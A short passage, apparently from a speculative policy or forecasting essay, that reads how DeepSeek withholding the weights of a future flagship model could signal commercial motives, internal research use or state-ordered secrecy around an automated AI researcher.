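| WAICO members receive private copies of an unpublished model | Controlled export in place of open release | An ordinary sale |

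A closed DeepSeek flagship would be the most striking of these signs, because DeepSeek has published the weights of every flagship since late 2024. If DeepSeek sold the model to foreign customers through its API while Moonshot and Zhipu kept publishing their weights, the reason would probably be commercial. If DeepSeek kept the model off its API as well, it might be using the model for its own research, or officials might have told it to keep the model secret. Either way, outsiders could learn that DeepSeek had an automated researcher only from how fast its later models improved.
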